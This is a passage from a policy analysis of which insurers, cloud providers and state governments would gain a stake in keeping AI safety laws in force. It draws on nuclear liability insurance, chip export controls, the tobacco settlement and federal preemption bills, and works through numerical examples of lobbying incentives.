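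The effects of compulsory insurance depend largely on its details. Trout compares a broad requirement with a narrow one. The broad version makes many developers and users of AI buy about $100 million of cover and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would compete for the business, set prices roughly and learn the risk from later claims. The narrow version applies only to the few developers at the frontier, requires at least $2 billion of cover and forbids insurers to exclude listed disasters, such as attacks with biological weapons. An insurer facing a payout of that size would have to study the models beforehand.

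The narrow version has a supply problem. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, at roughly 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year, and that probably none would sell policies well beyond $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Developer A in the earlier examples expects to lose $30 million a year to disasters, so its premium would be four to nearly seven times its expected loss. A would then have a very strong reason to seek repeal, and its insurers would have an equally direct reason to resist it.

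Trout's remedy is a mutual insurer that the developers own, which would return any surplus to them. If they failed to form one, they would face the threat of a compulsory pool of ordinary insurers. Either would have a near-monopoly, so it would keep most of what it gained by preventing accidents. *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly* (Hofmann, 2007) shows in a mathematical model that a monopoly insurer can bring about the best level of prevention for society when one client's precautions affect another's risk.

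A monopoly insurer might also defend a weak safety standard. In a negligence suit, courts tend to judge a company against its industry's usual practice. If one insurer covers every developer and pays for safety research that raises usual practice, all its clients become easier to sue. Trout concedes this and recommends strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm whether or not it was careless. The insurer then saves money only by preventing harm.

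Large developers can prove financial responsibility more easily than small ones. Google could point to its assets, or buy a policy from a *captive*, an insurance company that it owns. No outsider would then have money at risk, so none would check Google's models. A smaller developer would have to buy insurance or a bond. A bond issuer pays the victims and then recovers the money from the developer, so it cares mainly about whether the developer will stay solvent. Requiring this proof would burden small firms most, which could give large developers a stake in keeping the rule without making anyone safer.

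Voluntary discounts are the least intrusive option, but they are too small to matter to the largest developers. Suppose a developer pays 4 million dollars a year for the 50-million policy and can get 20 percent off by passing an independent safety check. It would save 800,000 dollars, well short of the 3 million that the yearly audit cost in the earlier example. The developer would therefore get the check only if it already needed one, as large developers will in Illinois. In that case, an insurer could require the full report as a condition of cover. This would save the insurer the cost of its own testing, giving it a modest stake in keeping the audit duty.

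### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build nuclear reactors without insurance, and insurers did not want to sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry private insurance, promised government money above that amount and capped the total that victims could recover. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with *retrospective payments*. If an accident costs more than the private insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, whoever caused it. The insurance is now about 500 million dollars for each site, and the contribution can reach roughly 160 million per reactor. Liability is capped at the insurance plus all the contributions, about 16 billion dollars. No accident has yet triggered the shared payments.

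Nuclear insurers responded much as Trout hopes AI insurers would. They formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on part of the required cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it rates as riskier. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, when the latest government estimate was once in 20,000. Later experience was closer to the insurers' estimate. However, they had a considerable advantage over anyone pricing AI, because the basic design of reactors changed slowly.

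It is much less certain that the shared payments made operators police one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and presents the grades to the assembled chief executives. But Congress had legislated for the shared payments four years earlier, and operators created nothing like the Institute until after the accident. The payment was then only 5 million dollars per reactor. Even with a 1 percent chance each year of a sufficiently bad accident elsewhere, it would have cost the owner of one reactor an average of 50,000 dollars a year, hardly enough to employ an inspector. If the same accident would have led the government to close every plant, the owner of a billion-dollar reactor faced an expected loss of 10 million dollars a year. Fear for the whole industry explains the timing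 better than the shared payments do. The payments are now 160 million dollars per reactor and may help to keep the inspections going.

Shared payments could matter more among AI developers, because there are so few of them. Suppose five developers each have the 1.5 percent yearly chance of a 2-billion-dollar disaster that A had earlier, and they split the cost of every disaster equally. Each would expect to pay 24 million dollars a year for the other four's accidents, which would give it a strong reason to inspect them. But it would bear only 400 million of the cost of its own disaster. The 3-million-dollar precaution that cut its risk by half a percentage point would then save it 2 million instead of 10 million, so it would no longer buy the precaution unless the others insisted. Price-Anderson reduces this problem by making the operator's own insurance pay first, with a premium that reflects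 its inspections. An AI version would also need a large first layer, which is the cover insurers are least willing to sell.

The Price-Anderson Act has lasted almost seventy years, and in 2024 Congress extended it for another forty. It gives insurers an assured market and nuclear operators a liability cap that they could hardly replace if the act lapsed. The cap is probably the main reason the industry has supported each renewal, since operators would otherwise have little cause to defend a duty to pay for one another's accidents.

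## Cloud providers

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together, and most developers rent them, mainly from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These companies charge by use, so they already measure how much computing each customer consumes. They can also cut a customer off in real time, as a bank can freeze an account, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer on the Institute for Law & AI's website. A provider is therefore well placed to tell a regulator who is behind a large training run, and to stop it.

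The three state laws make no use of cloud providers. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to record their customers' identities, assess whether those customers meant to train a model the bill covered, and be ready to shut those customers down. SB 53 left these duties out. American experience with such duties comes mostly from export controls, the federal rules on which foreign buyers may obtain advanced American chips. Those controls are meant to keep computing power from China, but they also show what makes a provider support a rule.

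### When a provider would fight

Suppose a safety rule requires a cloud provider to identify its large customers and report large training runs, which costs the provider $4 million a year. Customers pay nothing extra for being checked, so the provider would be $4 million a year better off without the rule.

The rule could also increase P's profits. It might bar developers from training at foreign data centres that skip the checks, which would bring P customers worth 16 million a year in profit. Or it might give P priority for new chips, so that 14,000 of them arrive three months sooner each year. A chip that earns a dollar of profit an hour makes about 2,190 dollars in three months, so the earlier deliveries would be worth about 30 million a year.

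| Rule (millions of dollars) | P's stake per year | Over five years | Value to P of a 20-point campaign to keep the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports only | −4 | −20 | −4 |
| Checks, with unchecked foreign rivals shut out | +12 | +60 | 12 |
| Checks, with earlier chips | +26 | +130 | 26 |

The campaign costs 10 million, as before, so P defends the rule only if the rule contains one of the paying terms. Without those terms, P would gain 4 million from an equally large campaign for repeal, too little to run one alone. But three providers like P would gain 12 million together, so their trade association could profitably campaign for repeal.

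A cloud provider, like a developer with legal immunity, would rather have the benefit without the duty. A legislature can limit this problem by giving the benefit only to providers whose checks an outsider has verified.

### Checking foreign customers

President Trump ordered the first identity checks in a January 2021 executive order meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who used large amounts of computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Later that year the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed that providers and their customers also report on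 frontier AI development, including the results of safety tests.

The customer-checking proposal would have brought cloud providers no new income. Providers that ran an approved programme against abuse could have been exempted from some of the checks, but this would only have reduced the cost of complying. Customers who disliked the questions could have moved to foreign competitors, which would have had no checks to make unless they resold American services.

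Microsoft had publicly favoured the general idea, proposing in its 2023 plan for governing AI that operators of AI data centres should know their customers, as banks must. Trade associations nevertheless complained about the burden of the 2024 proposal. These positions are compatible because checking a few dozen very large customers is much cheaper than verifying every foreign account.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department appears never to have finished either rule. None of the large providers seems to have pressed it to do so.

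### The 2025 chip export rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere and sorted countries into tiers, with quotas for the large middle group. A provider could avoid separate licences and the quotas by obtaining a trusted status called Data Center Validated End-User authorisation. In return, it had to meet security standards and limit where it built data centres. An American provider with the broadest status had to keep at least half of its advanced computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country.

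This gave the largest American providers an advantage over smaller and foreign rivals. Microsoft said at first that it could meet the security standards, and in February 2025 it asked the Trump administration to keep them but remove the quotas on the middle group. Oracle, a smaller American provider, had condemned the rule before BIS published it. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No large provider appears to have fought to save it.

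Trusted status is valuable only while everyone else needs a licence, and in May 2025 the likely alternative to the rule was that hardly anyone would need one. Suppose the status brought provider P 20 million a year from rivals, but limits on where P could build cost it 25 million a year and security checks cost 4 million. P would then be 9 million a year better off with no rule. If the alternative had been individual licences for every shipment, costing P 40 million a year, the same rule would have left P 31 million a year better off. A drafter who rewards providers with an exemption is therefore relying on the underlying restriction to last.

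For the next eighteen months the rule was on the books, but nobody enforced it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares BIS to someone who threw out a toaster before buying another. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Operators built data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours to serve these companies, which gave the operators a stake in the absence of a rule.

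BIS formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the trusted status for data centres, and brought in a replacement the same day. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. To show that they had no such knowledge, they must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A data centre that cannot supply this information may not get its chips. Like a fine, that risk gives data centres a reason to obey the rule but not to want it kept.

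The replacement does contain one term that benefits American providers. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempts recipients with American headquarters or parent companies, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American provider can thus equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American-run data centres get no such exception from the controls on serving Chinese customers. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the providers' letters may show how much they value the exemption.

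### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which Congress considered in 2025, offered cloud providers two benefits. Chipmakers would have had to satisfy American demand before selling advanced chips to China and other embargoed countries. The bill would also have let "trusted entities" export chips without government licences, which investingLive (2025) suggests would have made it easier for cloud providers to operate abroad.

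Both features appealed to companies that were short of chips and building data centres around the world. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they did too, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters could not immediately verify. Amazon had some reason to keep its support private, since both companies buy heavily from Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market and opposed the bill.

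Google and Meta took no position, possibly because of their businesses. Google trains largely on chips of its own design, so it had less to gain from priority access to Nvidia's. Meta buys many Nvidia chips but does not run a large cloud business, so it had less to gain from licence-free export. This is an inference, and it is weaker for Google because Amazon also designs AI chips.

The bill also drew criticism from outside the chip industry. CSIS, a Washington think tank, objected in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that it would restrict even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. The Decoder reports in *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* that some officials questioned the need for the act because the Commerce Department could already enforce export controls.

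Nvidia, with the White House's support, got the measure removed from the annual defence bill in late 2025. Banks has since said that Nvidia spent 5 million dollars and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him. If so, its campaign cost half as much as the one in the examples and protected a far larger stake. Nvidia took in 2.4 billion dollars from selling less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, even after years of restrictions.

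The episode shows that cloud providers can be persuaded to support a bill by terms that benefit them financially. It did not test whether they would defend a law they already benefited from.

Banks's successor bill, the AI Overwatch Act, had much better prospects in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the lawmakers who had to approve its inclusion in this year's defence bill have done so, although Congress has yet to pass the package. She connects the change to Nvidia's loss of standing in Washington since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November. She says the new bill would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres. American cloud providers might get more chips because China could not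 buy them, but they would lose Chinese customers abroad. Eastland does not mention cloud providers in her account of how the bill advanced.

### Selling the thing the rule restricts

Export controls take away some of a cloud provider's customers. A safety rule that led developers to train less would reduce sales to the provider's best customers, and the lost revenue could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork.

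Suppose frontier developers pay P a billion dollars a year for computing, of which 300 million is profit. If a rule reduced their use by 5 percent, P would lose 15 million a year, almost four times the cost of the checks in the table. The rule that shut out foreign rivals would leave P 3 million a year worse off, so P would no longer defend it. P's stake in the rule with earlier chips would fall from 26 million to 11 million a year, barely enough to justify the campaign. Some researchers have proposed requiring providers to get government approval before hosting the largest training runs, and providers would have good reason to resist this.

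This loss would be smaller during a chip shortage, because P could rent the idle chips to someone else. Some safety duties would raise demand, since testing and monitoring a model both use computing, as OpenAI found when it tightened its safeguards in August. Providers can charge for that computing, so they are more likely to support a duty to test than a limit on training.

Microsoft and Amazon, like Google, now train their own models, so they have different interests in the same rule as providers and as developers. Some providers also own shares in the developers they would have to report. Examining customers' training runs could reveal competitors' methods to a provider, and a power to refuse service could let it shut those competitors out. Such examinations would also do little about runs on a company's own machines. Google would be reporting on itself, and no provider would examine most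 of Meta's runs, because Meta trains largely in its own data centres. A safety rule needs to bind whoever controls the chips, whether or not they rent them out.

### What could carry over to safety rules

A safety rule could adopt identity checks with little change, including the requirement to find out who owns a customer and whom it is buying for. The checks would add little for OpenAI or Anthropic, since the authorities already know that these companies train frontier models. They would be more useful for finding an unknown developer, or one that had split itself into several small companies.

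Reporting could transfer too, but the threshold would have to change. The November rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. AI training commonly uses 16-bit operations, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second.

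At that speed, a run would take more than four years (about 1.3 × 10^8 seconds) to reach the 10^26 operations in the state laws. A rule meant to catch runs that finish in three months could set its speed threshold about 17 times higher and affect far fewer customers. The authorities would still have to add up reports from different providers, because a developer can divide its work among them.

Refusing service is harder to adapt to safety rules. A provider can look up where a customer's parent company is headquartered, but it would have to judge whether a developer has taken adequate precautions, and if it judged wrongly it would lose a large customer and perhaps face a lawsuit. It would be safer for providers to cut off service only on a regulator's order. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that even then, officials could use the power against companies that the governing party dislikes.

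A duty to report what American developers do in American data centres would need a new law, because export law concerns foreign access to American technology. WilmerHale doubts that export law supports every part of the November rule. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, and it backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill.

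States cannot offer the federal benefits either. Illinois cannot exempt a provider from export licences or move it up Nvidia's queue. Congress could limit licence-free exports to providers that report large training runs at home, which would give them a stake in the reporting as long as export controls made the exemption valuable. Many states, however, already exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. A state could limit that exemption to providers that check their customers and report large runs, and those providers would then lose money if the legislature repealed the scheme.

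## State governments

States write AI safety laws and also gain from them, though these gains are harder to measure than a company's profit. A governor or attorney general who wants to protect such a law has public lawyers and the attention of voters, which auditors and insurers lack.

AI safety rules give state governments authority, among other benefits. When a developer must report an incident to Illinois within 72 hours, the state's Attorney General learns of it from the company instead of from the news. The power to legislate also makes companies negotiate with states. OpenAI and Anthropic hired lobbyists in Springfield to bargain over SB 315, and they would have had little reason to do so if Congress had already preempted state law on the subject.

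Elected officials also want credit with voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two, and many people dislike data centres for reasons such as electricity bills, so a law on catastrophic risk probably earns less credit than the poll suggests. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican now weighing audit rules, sponsored a frontier AI bill that failed in early 2026. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill evidently did him no great harm, but he was also known for a law on social media data, so the result is weak evidence of how many votes the bill won him.

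An office with its own staff gives those people a reason to defend the law. New York's amended RAISE Act puts an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. According to the department, assessments on the firms it regulates cover its whole budget. If it funds the AI office the same way, developers will bear the cost. That would make the office harder to underfund than the agencies that enforce the Dodd-Frank Act, because cutting its budget would save taxpayers nothing.

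Fees that only cover an office's costs leave the state no richer, so the stake in keeping the rules belongs mainly to the office's staff and the department that houses it. Penalties are worth even less as income. Illinois would collect nothing if every developer complied, and if one developer a year paid the maximum of $1 million for a first violation, the money would be less than 0.002 percent of a state budget of more than $50 billion.

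### What the tobacco settlement did to the states

Larger payments would give a state a stronger stake, though not necessarily in safety. In November 1998, 46 states settled their lawsuits against the four largest American cigarette companies. The companies accepted limits on advertising and agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, with further payments after that. Each state gets a fixed percentage of a yearly sum that rises and falls with the number of cigarettes the companies ship nationwide.

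Suppose the companies pay $8 billion a year and one state's share is 2 percent, or $160 million. If the state's own anti-smoking campaign cuts national shipments by half a percent, total payments fall by about $40 million and the state loses only $800,000. But if a company that supplies half the money stopped paying, the state would lose $80 million. A state therefore had little reason to tolerate smoking at home but a strong reason to keep the companies solvent.

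In 2003 the states acted to protect their tobacco payments. An Illinois court had ordered Philip Morris, the largest of the four companies, to pay $10.1 billion over its marketing of light cigarettes. The company warned that the $12 billion bond required to appeal could bankrupt it and stop its next payment to the states. More than thirty attorneys general, whose offices had fought the company a few years earlier, asked the judge to reduce the bond, and he did. The state supreme court later threw out the award.

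The tobacco settlement also gave states a financial reason to enforce a law that made cigarette makers outside the deal put money in escrow. If the settling companies lost market share to those outsiders, a state's payments could fall unless it had enforced the law diligently. Arbitrators later found that several states had not. The law mostly protected the settling companies from cheaper rivals, but payments that depend on a state's enforcement record could equally be used to support an AI safety law.

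A tax on AI developers' sales would give a state a financial interest in those sales, unlike a flat fee that covers the cost of an AI office and does not grow when developers sell more. An article in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, suggests a federal "token tax", a charge on the units of text that AI models process. The government could invest the money in a permanent fund like those that Alaska and Norway built from oil revenue, and the article notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for such a fund. This might be a fair way to share the profits of AI, but a treasury that depended on the tax would lose money whenever a safety rule slowed developers down.

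Taxes on data centres raise the same problem for states. *Resources* points out that communities usually support local oil, gas and coal producers despite the pollution, because of the jobs, the royalties and the public revenue for schools. Data centres have not yet won the same support, and local opposition has delayed or stopped about $156 billion of projects. If a state collects $300 million a year from data centres, and its legislators fear that their safety law will drive away even 2 percent of that revenue, they expect to lose $6 million a year by keeping the law. That is more than the law is worth to them if they value the authority and credit they get from it at $4 million a year. Legislators might act on this fear even though it would often be mistaken, since existing state laws apply to developers, not buildings, and moving the computers would not escape them.

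### Ceilings and floors

Federal preemption can take away most of what a state gains from its law. A federal ceiling bars states from going beyond the federal rules, while a floor bars only weaker state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as a ceiling in July 2026, and Trahan is now rewriting it as a floor.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The very largest would also have a licensed verification body review their precautions at least every six months. Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws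 that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

California's incident-reporting rule is weaker than the federal bill's because it normally allows 15 days for a report. Illinois's audit requirement is stricter for some companies. For example, Illinois would require an audit of a frontier model developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years, but the federal bill would not.

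| | No federal law | FRONTIER Act as a ceiling | FRONTIER Act as a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports (California's weaker rule) | To California, normally within 15 days | To the Commerce Department within 72 hours | To the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and California may set a shorter deadline |
| Audit of the developer above (Illinois's stricter rule) | Every year | None | Every year |

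Under the federal floor, Illinois keeps its audit, along with the resulting fees, reports and credit. California would have to tighten its rule to keep it, so a floor gives states with weak laws a reason to strengthen them. Under the federal ceiling, neither state can act, and the fees go to the Commerce Department.

Even under the ceiling, a state attorney general who opted in would receive the incident reports and could sue developers for up to a million dollars a day for each violation. The suit would stop if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations. The bill does not specify who keeps the money. State attorneys general would therefore gain a modest stake in the federal law, while state legislators and AI offices would lose theirs.

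A floor also protects the federal rule. Suppose a developer spends 12 million dollars a year on duties under a federal ceiling, which comes to 60 million over five years. A campaign that cut the rule's chance of survival by 20 percentage points would be worth 12 million to the developer, so it would have reason to run one that cost 10 million. Under a floor, strict state laws might still impose 10 million of those yearly duties after the federal rule was repealed. Repeal would then save the developer only 2 million a year, or 10 million over five years, and the same campaign would be worth only 2 million. To save the full 12 million a year, the developer would have to defeat both the federal rule and the state rules.

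Which state rules survive will depend largely on how the federal floor is worded. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would judge whether a state law is "more protective". If courts compare one duty at a time, Illinois keeps its audit. Illinois could lose its whole statute if they compare entire laws, because it has no equivalent of the twice-yearly federal review.

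### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In 2025 the House attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Leicht argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that the moratorium failed because it offered nothing in return for blocking state laws, so every group worried about any harm from AI could unite against it.

President Trump then acted against state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge those laws in court. States whose AI laws counted as "onerous" would also lose access to non-deployment funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, from BEAD, the $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

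Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Federal law can displace state law, but an executive order cannot do so by simple declaration, so the order relies on lawsuits and money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is implicitly preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this either. Colorado had already replaced its act with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

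Even a doubtful threat raises the expected cost of keeping a law. Suppose a state expects to receive $200 million of the broadband money at risk and values its AI law at $4 million a year, or $20 million over five years. If it sees a 5 percent chance of losing the money because of the law, its expected loss is $10 million and it keeps the law. Above a 10 percent chance, it would do better to repeal the law. The threat therefore works best on a state that takes it seriously and places little value on its law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer.

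In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan brought preemption back to Congress in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that also proposed licensed verification bodies. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the preemption, warning that the technology industry would use it to get courts to strike down other state measures.

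The sponsors split the draft into separate bills, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 of the act covers fewer subjects than the draft's three-year freeze but has no expiry date, so a state would lose less of its power, but permanently unless Congress changed the law.

The July bill has other gaps. A court might read "new" obligations as those that states create after the act passes, which would spare the three existing laws despite the sponsors' stated aim. Section 9 also protects any company that builds or owns an AI model, including companies too small for the bill's own duties, so nobody could make those companies disclose catastrophic risks. Yet a state law that barred the release of dangerous models, as the first version of the RAISE Act would have done, does not clearly fall under transparency, auditing or incident reporting. States might therefore be able to forbid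 a release even though they could not require a report, unless a court found that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan's office published a new summary of the bill in which "floor preemption" replaced the ceiling. The office had not released the full text by 29 November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House in January, which makes a ceiling less likely. A floor is still not likely to become law, because Democrats will have only 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

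### Utah and Connecticut

Federal pressure did work in Utah, a Republican state. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required developers above 10^26 training operations and 500 million dollars in revenue to publish a safety plan. If they ran popular chatbots that children were likely to use, they would also have needed a child protection plan. Developers would have had to report incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate.

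The trade association CCIA, which fought the Illinois audit, also opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March. On 7 May it asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto the bill, which it warned "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

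A president may have more power than a trade association to stop a state law, but the two bills' outcomes could have other explanations. The White House was writing to legislators of its own party, who might need its support on other matters, while CCIA had little to offer a Democratic governor. The bills also differed in content, and Utah's might have failed without the letter. Utah had not yet gained anything from its bill, however. Its AI policy office had never received a report under it, and no developer had paid for compliance, so its supporters in the Senate had only a proposal to defend.

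### The case for one national standard

Supporters of a single national standard can point out that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a state that regulates training regulates it for the whole country, although voters elsewhere have no say in its legislature. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argued in written testimony to the House that matters affecting the nation's economic and political stability belong to the federal government alone, and that silence from Congress is not an invitation for states to act. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told a House subcommittee that America needed a national framework to win what he called the computational revolution. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warned against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk's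 *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The total therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and no independent estimate supports it.

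Even if the assumptions were right, the estimate would have little bearing on the FRONTIER Act. Wagener counted state AI bills on every subject, with 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The act would displace rules about catastrophic risk, which three states have, and those rules share most of their definitions and thresholds. The industry has a better argument that state rules could diverge in the future. New York's proposed fines of $3 million a day show that states can depart from a common template, and a federal floor would not stop them.

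In July, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill. CCIA was not among them, although the bill then contained the ceiling CCIA wanted. The bill also required yearly audits, which CCIA had opposed in Illinois. A company that objects mainly to audits might be better off under a few state laws than under one national law that requires them.

### Trading preemption for safety rules

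Before the midterm elections, Leicht proposed a bargain in which developers and their allies would get preemption of a fairly broad range of state AI laws, in exchange for giving safety advocates narrow but strong federal rules for frontier models. He thought enacting SB 53 nationally would not be enough to win the advocates over, because they saw little risk of losing it, and suggested at least a light form of testing before release.

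He reasoned that both sides should settle early because both were losing influence. He expected children's safety and jobs to crowd out catastrophic risk as AI became a mass political issue, and he doubted that unions or child-safety groups would use their influence on rules for frontier AI. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had $100 million to spend and could frighten legislators away from safety groups.

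The June draft was close to this trade. According to LawAI, its provisions on catastrophic risk included transparency and incident duties like those in SB 53, licensed verifiers, and 100 million dollars a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft turned a floor into a federal ceiling, and his group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Supporters of preemption have since lost strength in the elections, as Leicht predicted. His fear for frontier safety looks weaker for now, since Trahan's rewrite adds duties for frontier developers instead of dropping them, but the rewrite is not law.

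The trade has a further problem that Leicht does not discuss. The states would lose authority through preemption without being party to the trade, and they would then have less reason to watch over the federal rules. Developers would already have preemption and could return to Congress to weaken the duties they had accepted in exchange.

Under the July bill, the ceiling on state rules could apply without the federal requirements. The ceiling would take effect immediately, but most developers would have a year before they had to publish a federal framework or undergo an audit. Review by licensed verifiers would begin only after the Commerce Department had licensed one with room for clients. An administration that disliked the review could prevent it by licensing nobody, and states would still be unable to require a similar review.

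A limit like the draft's three years would give developers a reason to keep their side of the bargain, because they would have to ask Congress to renew the preemption. But in three years a state could close its office and lose its staff. Congress could instead let preemption begin on each subject only when the matching federal duty takes effect, and end if that duty lapses or the government stops carrying it out. States would keep their laws, which would apply again if preemption ended, so developers that wanted to avoid them would need the federal rule to keep working.

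## How a concentrated market changes the stakes

A company that campaigns for a rule pays the full cost of the campaign but shares the benefit with every other company that wants the rule kept. The fewer such companies there are, the larger its share of the benefit, and the AI industry has few at every level.

Economists usually measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

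| Market | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure, worldwide revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,350 |
| Language models, spending by businesses, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | At least 2,770 |
| AI chips, computing power in use, start of 2026 | Nvidia more than 60% | More than 3,600 |

The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). They cover all rented computing, of which AI makes up about a third. The top three providers' share fell slightly, from 63 percent in the first quarter, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026), to 61 percent in the third. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports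 that two developers, xAI and Anthropic, have entered the top ten with market shares of 3 and 2 percent.

The model shares come from a December 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and leave out consumers, who mostly use ChatGPT. The chip share is an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that includes chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia's share is higher in estimates that count only chips sold on the open market.

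### Why a few firms organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often act together when large ones don't. If a campaign benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped pay for it, each member would rather let the others pay. A member will pay for the whole campaign alone only if its own share of the benefit is larger than the cost.

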